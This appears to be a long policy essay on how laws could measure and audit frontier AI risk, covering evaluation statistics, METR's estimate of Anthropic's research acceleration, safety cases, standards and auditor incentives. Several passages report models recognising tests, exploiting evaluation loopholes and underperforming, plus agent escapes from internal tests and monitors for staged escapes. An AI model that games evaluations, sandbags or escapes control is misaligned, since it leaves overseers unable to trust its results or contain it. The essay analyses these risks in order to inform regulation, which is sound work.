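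When the number of trials n is large, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also applied to the staged escapes in the discussion of the White House accord.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still plausible | Failures if that rate applied to a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 million |
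| 300 | About 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 billion | About one in a billion | 1 |

Very few of a billion uses will be attempts to build a weapon, so the last column is not a forecast. If one use in 100,000 is a serious attempt, there will be 10,000 attempts, and a 1 percent failure rate would let 100 of them succeed. A model can therefore pass a test that sounds thorough and still fail many times in use, and no evaluator could run enough trials for the rarest and worst harms.

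The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks. If evaluators used 30 requests and repeated each one ten times, they might learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 10 percent. Attackers also do not choose their methods at random. Once someone publishes a method that works on almost any request, the failure rate for people who know it is near 100 percent, whatever the average was in the laboratory.

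The outcome of a legal test can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a statute allows a failure rate of at most 0.5 percent, and a model completes 300 trials without a failure. A model exactly at the limit would have a 22 percent chance of that result, so it does not prove that the model complies. It also gives no reason to think that the model breaks the law. The side with the burden of proof would therefore lose, whether that is the developer trying to prove compliance or the government trying to prove a violation.

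### Effort, saturation and averages

A score depends on how hard the evaluators try. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI researchers let models generate ten times as much text during a simulated attack, and performance improved by up to 59 percent with no extra skill needed from the person running the attack. The tools a model can use also matter. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress, one of its four measures showed none, possibly because that benchmark gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

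A developer that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything, by running a short test with few tools. The EU's code deals with this by requiring evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. A statute with a numerical cut-off would also have to set the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, then revise them as computing gets cheaper.

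As models improve, a fixed test also becomes less precise at the levels of ability a legislator would most want to measure. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would take) that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test, and METR had few longer tasks. If the law had imposed stricter duties at 24 hours, this measurement could not have settled whether they applied.

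A report that gives only a model's average accuracy can make the model look more dependable than it is, even if the average is measured precisely. For example, if a model has a 97 percent chance of answering any question in a test correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the same question right five times in a row is only about 86 percent (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86).

How much a model's consistency matters in a legal test depends on what the test is for. Someone who wants to break into a network can keep trying, so a test of dangerous ability should look for the model's best performance. But a safeguard has to hold every time. If a model has a 97 percent chance of refusing a dangerous request on each independent try, its average refusal rate looks quite good, yet a person who asks 100 times has a 95 percent chance of getting an answer.

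### When a pass means less than a fail

The obstacles so far concern the evaluators, but the models' behaviour can also make evaluations less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or perform below its ability, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

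A high score is therefore stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. A model that completes an attack without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have had too little time or too few tools, or may not have tried. A law could reasonably impose controls on a model because of a single well-documented success, but it should require more than failed tests before treating a model as safe.

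Safety engineers have made a broader version of this point. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases, in their view, rely too much on the developer having found no problem just before release. A badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

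AI developers can fairly answer that an engineer can calculate the load at which a turbine blade will break, but nobody can yet tell from a model's design whether it will be able to hack a bank, so tests matter more for AI. But Feakins and colleagues are right that a regulator could also ask what a developer left out of the training data, who could stop a training run, and what staff did about earlier warnings. Inspectors can check all of these without relying on how the model behaves when tested.

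### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

A developer's rivals, critics and regulators usually cannot repeat the tests behind its safety claims, because the company keeps the questions, the scoring rules or the model private. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this an "evidential inversion" because the most important claims about frontier safety are often the hardest to check, whereas in most machine learning research more important claims come with more evidence. In their view, Mythos Preview shows that the problem remains even under the most cooperative disclosure now available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI tested the model, but important sections of the risk assessment remained redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

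Some secrecy is justified, since a set of questions about weapons could itself be dangerous. The paper proposes three levels of disclosure for research presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference:

| Level | What the developer shares | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Questions, code, scoring rules and model version | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Controlled | The same material, but only with a confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong claim with stated limits |
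| Restricted | Only a description and the reasons for secrecy | Background; it cannot justify a release |

The rule for the restricted level would adapt well to legislation. A developer could keep its evidence entirely to itself, but could not then use it to show that a model was below a dangerous threshold. CAISI and AISI already have access to some unreleased models by agreement, so they could privately repeat a sample of a company's tests. Two laboratories would still need to agree on the budget, tools and scoring to expect the same result.

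### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of the most important thresholds in its own policy, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI worries safety researchers because models could improve faster than people can test them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, which the company says its newest model is not close to doing.

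The second is a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings the progress that would take two "at baseline". The baseline takes account of the fastest extended progress the company had seen without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The company meets this part of the threshold if it observes or expects such a doubling.

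METR examined the question from inside the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. Its team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. The published result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure varied with the method, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out:

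| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its index showed, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The result also depends on which of Anthropic's models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That is much harder to argue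 when unreleased models are included, but only the company and those it invites can test them.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

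The public cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

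### Less than two, or roughly two

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a great deal, but said the speedup was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also conceded there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

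METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. A company could therefore cross the threshold without creating an immediate danger, which makes it an early warning and a poor trigger for a ban.

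Anthropic's position then changed within days. On 2 November, it told investors in a draft prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November, it had determined that it had done so. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on "what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and the company's forecasts were among the material METR could not publish.

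It makes sense to let expectations count because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in test scores, so a company that waits for proof will act late. Under its policy, once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and test its models more systematically. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a pause.

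In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, interprets METR's published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on what the company could observe. Anthropic has therefore met its threshold under two careful readings of the same policy, but for different reasons.

### Why the unit of measurement matters

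"AI doubles the pace of research" would be ambiguous as a legal test. It could mean at least three things: researchers finish their work twice as fast, they write twice as much code, or the models improve twice as quickly. Cotra uses a rough calculation to show how much the first and third can differ.

1. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Other reasonable assumptions give a figure between two and three.
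2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much. The range becomes four to nine.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

On these assumptions, a law triggered by a doubling in researchers' productivity would have applied long before one triggered by a doubling in model progress. The conversion between the two is disputed. A researcher at METR (2026) had guessed in July that overall progress would double when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

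Counting lines of code is easier but misleading. The same note warns that AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same result, and that much of the extra code is work nobody would have bothered to do before. Asking staff also has problems. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models, but METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

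### What a court could do with such a threshold

Suppose a statute required extra safeguards once AI had doubled a developer's pace of progress, and a regulator sued Anthropic in October 2026 for not having them. In an ordinary civil case, the regulator would have to show that a doubling was more likely than not. The best estimate of the speedup was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so a judge would face roughly even odds. Expert witnesses on each side would defend different methods. A criminal court would have to acquit, because it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

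Secrecy would hinder a court less than it hinders the public. A judge can order a company to produce internal forecasts and let the other side's experts read them under a confidentiality order. Congress could do something similar, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. Neither step would remove the uncertainty that METR's team still had after seeing the evidence.

The company's own determination would be simple to prove, since Anthropic put it in a public filing. But a law that imposed duties from the date of such a statement would burden a developer that admits to crossing a line and not one that never checks. A duty that depended on what the company expected would similarly tempt it to stop writing down forecasts. A statute could avoid this by requiring every large developer to make a quarterly forecast using a prescribed method and to keep the data for inspectors.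 A court would then have the more familiar task of deciding whether the company had followed the method and whether its forecast was honest and reasonable.

Judges are also used to comparing what a company said with what it knew. SB 53 prohibits some false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so California's attorney general could ask why a company expressed more certainty in the public version of a risk report than in the private one. Anthropic would have a respectable defence for its August wording, because its central estimate was below two. The court could decide such a case from documents, without measuring the pace of research.

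If legislators still want a numerical trigger, they can specify whether the upper or lower end of the statistical range has to cross it. A rule that applied once the upper end passed two would have covered Anthropic in October, while one based on the lower end would not. The upper-end rule suits light duties, such as giving inspectors access or reporting more often. The lower-end rule suits a restriction on development, which should also require separate evidence of danger. The upper-end rule also gives developers a reason to measure carefully, because poor data widens the range and brings them under the duties sooner, whereas under the lower-end rule a wider range helps them avoid coverage.

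## Technical standards and auditors

A legislature can require developers to follow a technical standard instead of writing a test into the statute. Experts can then revise the standard without a new vote, and the legislature can appoint auditors to check that developers follow it. For frontier AI, existing standards cover how a company should organise its safety work, and some drafts cover how to run a test, but very few specify how safe a model has to be.

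### Processes, tests and limits

Standards for a model's safeguards against weapons advice, for example, could cover management, testing or performance. A management standard requires the developer to put someone in charge of testing the safeguards, keep records and act on the results. A test standard prescribes the method, such as how many experts attack the safeguards, for how long, and which answers count as a failure. A performance standard sets the required result, such as that no more than one in 1,000 serious attempts to bypass the safeguards may succeed. Performance standards are useless without an agreed test, and courts can do little with test results unless there is also a pass mark.

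The best-known American document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is a voluntary management standard. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. In March, NIST (2026) listed among its tasks a revision of the framework that would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change but would not add a limit on risk.

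An outside body can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct any problems it finds, but it chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, but its models entered other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. This did not necessarily breach the standard, which governs how a company manages AI and does not guarantee what its models will do.

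European harmonised standards have more legal force, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed their original deadline, and the draft on quality management opened for public comment only in October 2025. No harmonised standard yet covers the duties on frontier models. Until one does, developers can rely on the code of practice.

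CAISI is working mainly on test methods. President Trump's September order on terminology renamed it, though Dickey's *AI by any other name* points out that the order did not change existing legal definitions. NIST's web page for the body, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists helping industry develop voluntary standards among its tasks. On 24 November the center published a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An earlier draft covers question sets and similar automated tests. NIST's announcement of that draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

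| Document | Kind of standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Management | Voluntary; NIST has instructions to revise it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management | In force; companies can seek certification |
| European harmonised standards | Management and some testing | Late; written for high-risk systems, not frontier models |
| Federal guide to incidents in training and testing | Management | Voluntary; published in October 2026 |
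| CAISI guide to automated tests | Test | Draft; comments were due by 31 March 2026 |
| CAISI guide to measuring uplift | Test | Draft; comments due by 22 February 2027 |

According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), another NIST draft, from August, sets out a four-stage method that helps each organisation build its own evaluation instead of using a common one. This suits a hospital choosing software, but two developers that each designed their own test could not compare their scores. NIST's new evaluation platform may be more useful to a regulator. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the questions.

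The guide to incidents could help legislators most immediately, because it supplies a definition they lack. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, from monitoring agents to notifying government. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The FRONTIER Act leaves "loss of control" undefined. Under the guide's definition, an incident would count even if staff were watching the agent and could have switched it off. If an agent's instructions were very broad, people could still dispute whether an action was uninstructed, just as they could dispute what counts as "unintended" under the White House accord.

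### One in a billion

Aviation shows what a performance standard looks like. American and European rules require that any system failure likely to destroy a large airliner be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than one chance in a billion per flight hour. They reached that figure in three steps:

1. Older airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours.
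2. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse.
3. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this severity, so each could have only a hundredth of the allowance: 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses numerical safety goals. Under goals it adopted in 1986, living near a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a person's risk of dying in an accident. A related benchmark allows serious damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. If each of the country's roughly 94 reactors were exactly at that limit, one would suffer such damage about once a century. These goals guide the commission's rules and do not bind each plant directly, but they give engineers and critics common figures to debate.

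No AI developer offers an equivalent. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve safety frameworks they assessed in 2025 stated a maximum risk as a combination of probability and severity. xAI described harm of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI described thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but neither said what probability of such an event it would accept. None of the frameworks set a measurable target for safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

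A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it states that level. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit lets outsiders examine that choice and notice if the company later loosens the limit.

The difficulty is in showing that a model meets such a limit. Suppose a law allowed each developer a chance of one in 10,000 per year of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people. A developer might estimate that 100 people a year will seriously seek its model's help with such an attack, that its safeguards will fail 1 percent of them, and that 1 percent of those who get help will succeed:

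100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 attacks a year

That is one attack per century, a hundred times the limit. But all three inputs are guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one attack in 100,000 years to ten a year. That range is too wide for an honest developer to prove that it complied. It also lets a careless developer choose inputs that put the estimate below the limit.

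Aircraft engineers have a similar problem, because nobody can test a part for a billion hours. They solve it by combining parts that fail independently. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. AI safeguards are much less independent. Three filters that each miss 1 percent of dangerous requests would together miss one in a million if their failures were unrelated, but one in 100 if the same trick defeats all three.

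Aviation regulators do not assign a probability to errors in an aircraft's software, because nobody can reliably estimate how many remain. Instead, they require more rigorous development and checking for software whose failure would be more dangerous. This exception also weakens the case for copying aviation's numbers for AI. Engineers understand AI models far less well than ordinary software, so requiring one overall probability for a model would apply a method that aviation does not use even for ordinary code.

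Limits on particular safeguards are more realistic. China's 95 percent refusal rate is one example, though it mostly concerns prohibited content. The EU code's requirement to protect models against a criminal group with up to €1 million comes close to being such a limit. A regulator could also require monitors to catch a set share of staged escapes. It would have to choose that share by judgement, because no accident record yet links detection rates to levels of harm. It would also face the sampling and gaming problems that affect any capability test.

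### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Regulators in several industries ask for a safety case when no single number is enough to show that a system is safe. In this document, the operator states its claims, explains why the evidence supports them, and identifies the conditions in which the system is safe. The operator updates the document from the start of design until the system goes out of use. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and others have since adopted them for cars, healthcare and tall buildings.

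A developer's main claim about a new AI model might be that releasing it will not materially raise the risk of a biological attack. Stelling and colleagues describe three ways to support such a claim. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to help, or that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could help. For the risk that a model acts on its own, the developer can also argue that the model is unlikely to try. Each argument needs different evidence, such as trials with novices to show inability or the results of attacks on the safeguards to show that they work. An auditor can then look for the weakest step in the reasoning.

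A safety case has an advantage over a checklist because the developer must justify its approach to a particular model and cannot just point to completed procedures. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and AISI has published outlines of several. Feakins and colleagues criticize some of this early work. In one outline, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough.

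A more serious objection is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly worries that writing safety cases will distort developers' thinking, and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, throughout development. That is good practice, but a company in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to leave writing the safety case until the end.

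One remedy is to pay a separate team to write the strongest case against release, and to give it to the regulator alongside the developer's argument. Feakins and colleagues are wary of a related idea, the "risk case", which British defence authorities considered and rejected. Their objection is weaker if the opposing document challenges the developer's argument rather than replacing it.

A safety case cannot establish how much risk is acceptable. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes numerical targets that help its inspectors judge the cases they receive. Without something similar, an AI regulator could receive a well-organised argument that a model is "acceptably safe" but have no agreed standard for what counts as acceptable.

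### What happened with financial controls

Accounting offers a precedent for turning a voluntary framework into law. In 1992, five American associations of accountants and finance executives, known together as COSO, published a framework for internal control, the procedures that help keep a company's accounts accurate and its assets safe. It covered practices such as assessing risks, requiring approval for payments, and monitoring whether staff follow the rules, and no law required companies to adopt it.

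After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year and, for larger companies, requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. The act did not name a framework for these assessments. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission required managers to use a suitable, recognised framework written by a body that had consulted the public. It confirmed that COSO's framework qualified, and most American companies chose it.

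The Securities and Exchange Commission expected managers' assessments of their companies' financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to cost about $91,000 per company on average, not counting the auditor. In an industry survey of 217 mostly large companies, the total cost, including the auditor, averaged about $4.4 million in the first year. The first standard for auditing these controls, issued in 2004, led auditors to test minor controls in great detail. In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the act created to supervise auditors, replaced it with a standard that directed them to the risks most likely to cause a serious error.

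Congress could follow the same steps for AI by requiring a recognised framework, letting an agency decide which frameworks qualify, and giving an oversight board the power to correct the auditing rules. NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 could fill the role of COSO's framework.

The parallel fails where AI most needs help, which is in deciding whether a model is safe enough. COSO's framework is also a management standard, but separate accounting rules determine whether a company has reported its revenue correctly, and an auditor can check the figure against invoices and bank records. AI auditors have no comparable rules for judging safety. Congress was also able to rely on ten years of experience with COSO's framework and on large, established audit firms. A company that discovers an accounting error can restate its accounts, but it cannot take back stolen model weights.

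### What an auditor needs to see

The most detailed proposal for AI audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to check a developer's safety claims against private evidence and to judge its practices against outside standards. Some of them work for organisations that carry out assessments, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if demand grew. They grade audits by how much confidence a reader should have in the result:

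| Assurance level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | When the paper expected it to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, through its ordinary interface; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, training logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
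| 3, high | Several years | All models and weights, and any decision or process | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus checks on the chips and surprise inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the model being tested. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and can discover that the company reported only the favourable ones, but may still miss a deliberate deception. A level 3 audit should expose most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, and a level 4 audit is meant to detect even fairly small ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading developers. METR's 2026 study of the pace of research at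 Anthropic had features of levels 1 and 2, though it did not cover the company's safety as a whole.

A common mistake is to audit one part of a company and draw a conclusion about the rest. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose public product is well protected while an internal model has fewer safeguards and wider access. The escapes of summer 2026 began in internal tests, so an auditor who examined only products on sale would have missed the conditions that led to them. An audit can also become outdated if the company changes a filter or gives a model a new tool the day after the auditor finishes, so Brundage and colleagues propose that conclusions lapse automatically after important changes.

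Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. A spy could steal a model's weights from an auditor who can copy them, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry secrets from one to another. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, as specialists do when they examine a company before a merger. The developer must not watch the tests or train on the questions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

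In practice, as of January 2026, most outside evaluators could use only what ordinary customers could, and early access rarely began more than a few weeks before a launch. Some evaluators found that a company had changed the model partway through a test, which made the earlier results useless. A statute that requires an audit without guaranteeing access could leave auditors in the same position. Even with full access, auditors could still have no outside standard to apply. Those under Illinois's law will compare a developer with its own framework, and those under the White House accord will check whether controls work "as intended".

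### Too few auditors, and who should pay them

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time for organisations that specialise in assessing frontier AI safety. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Conventional security firms can check passwords and data centres, but few have experience testing whether a model hides its abilities.

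If a level 2 audit takes ten people six months, auditing ten developers each year would take 50 person-years of work, which a field of this size could manage in theory. But the same people also test new models before release, and AI companies can offer them much higher salaries. Nor can a biology specialist replace a security specialist. If a law requires more audits than competent people can carry out, less competent people will do the rest. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose accrediting auditors, letting specialist firms work together under a lead auditor, and publishing regular estimates of how much work the field can handle.

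Deciding who should pay AI auditors may be harder than training them. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from consulting for it, so an unfavourable report could have cost the firm both sources of income. Because there are only about five leading AI laboratories, an auditor that lost one as a client could lose a fifth of its market.

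An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund, and have other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

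The experiment made three changes at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating an AI audit. Still, a government could copy all three changes and fund them with a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues find such arrangements promising but do not recommend one, because evidence is limited.

Another option is to have insurers pay for audits, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But this incentive doesn't cover losses above the policy's limit. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that would prevent only the larger one.

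### Competing private regulators, or government first

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are based on Hadfield and Clark's idea of regulatory markets, which goes beyond auditing. Competing private regulators would also decide how developers should achieve the outcomes government wants, and government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver those outcomes.

The design depends on government being able to tell which private regulators are doing badly. It could compare crash rates for self-driving cars every year, but it might wait a very long time for comparable evidence about catastrophes. Suppose the acceptable chance of disaster is one in 10,000 per developer per year, and a lax regulator approves five developers at ten times that risk. The expected wait for a disaster would still be 200 years. Until then, the lax regulator's record would look exactly like a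 strict one's, and developers would have a good reason to choose the lax regulator because it would probably be cheaper and faster.

European medical device regulation shows how private certification can fail. Manufacturers choose among competing private bodies to certify their devices for sale across the EU. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the material when inspectors visited. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. TÜV Rheinland was deceived rather than captured by its client, but it had little reason to arrive unannounced or look for fraud.

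Some critics of private verification, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, want government to do the first audits itself. Brundage and colleagues object that governments struggle to match private salaries, adapt slowly, and would hold too much power if they did the audits as well as writing and enforcing the rules. But by their own figures, Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo Research combined, which weakens the point about salaries. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had far fewer resources. The concern about power is stronger in the United States, where the Commerce Department took two models off the market in June without publishing its evidence. CAISI also has a conflict of interest, because its remit includes helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation.

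A private market would still depend on government, though. Officials would have to set the outcomes, license the verifiers and notice when one was too lenient. To catch lenient verifiers before a disaster, officials would need to repeat some audits themselves, so they would need the skills to perform them. Starting with government audits would build those skills and produce worked examples for private firms to follow. Private specialists could join the government's teams from the start, under contracts that gave developers no say in who examined them. They could take over more of the work once officials could reliably detect a bad audit.
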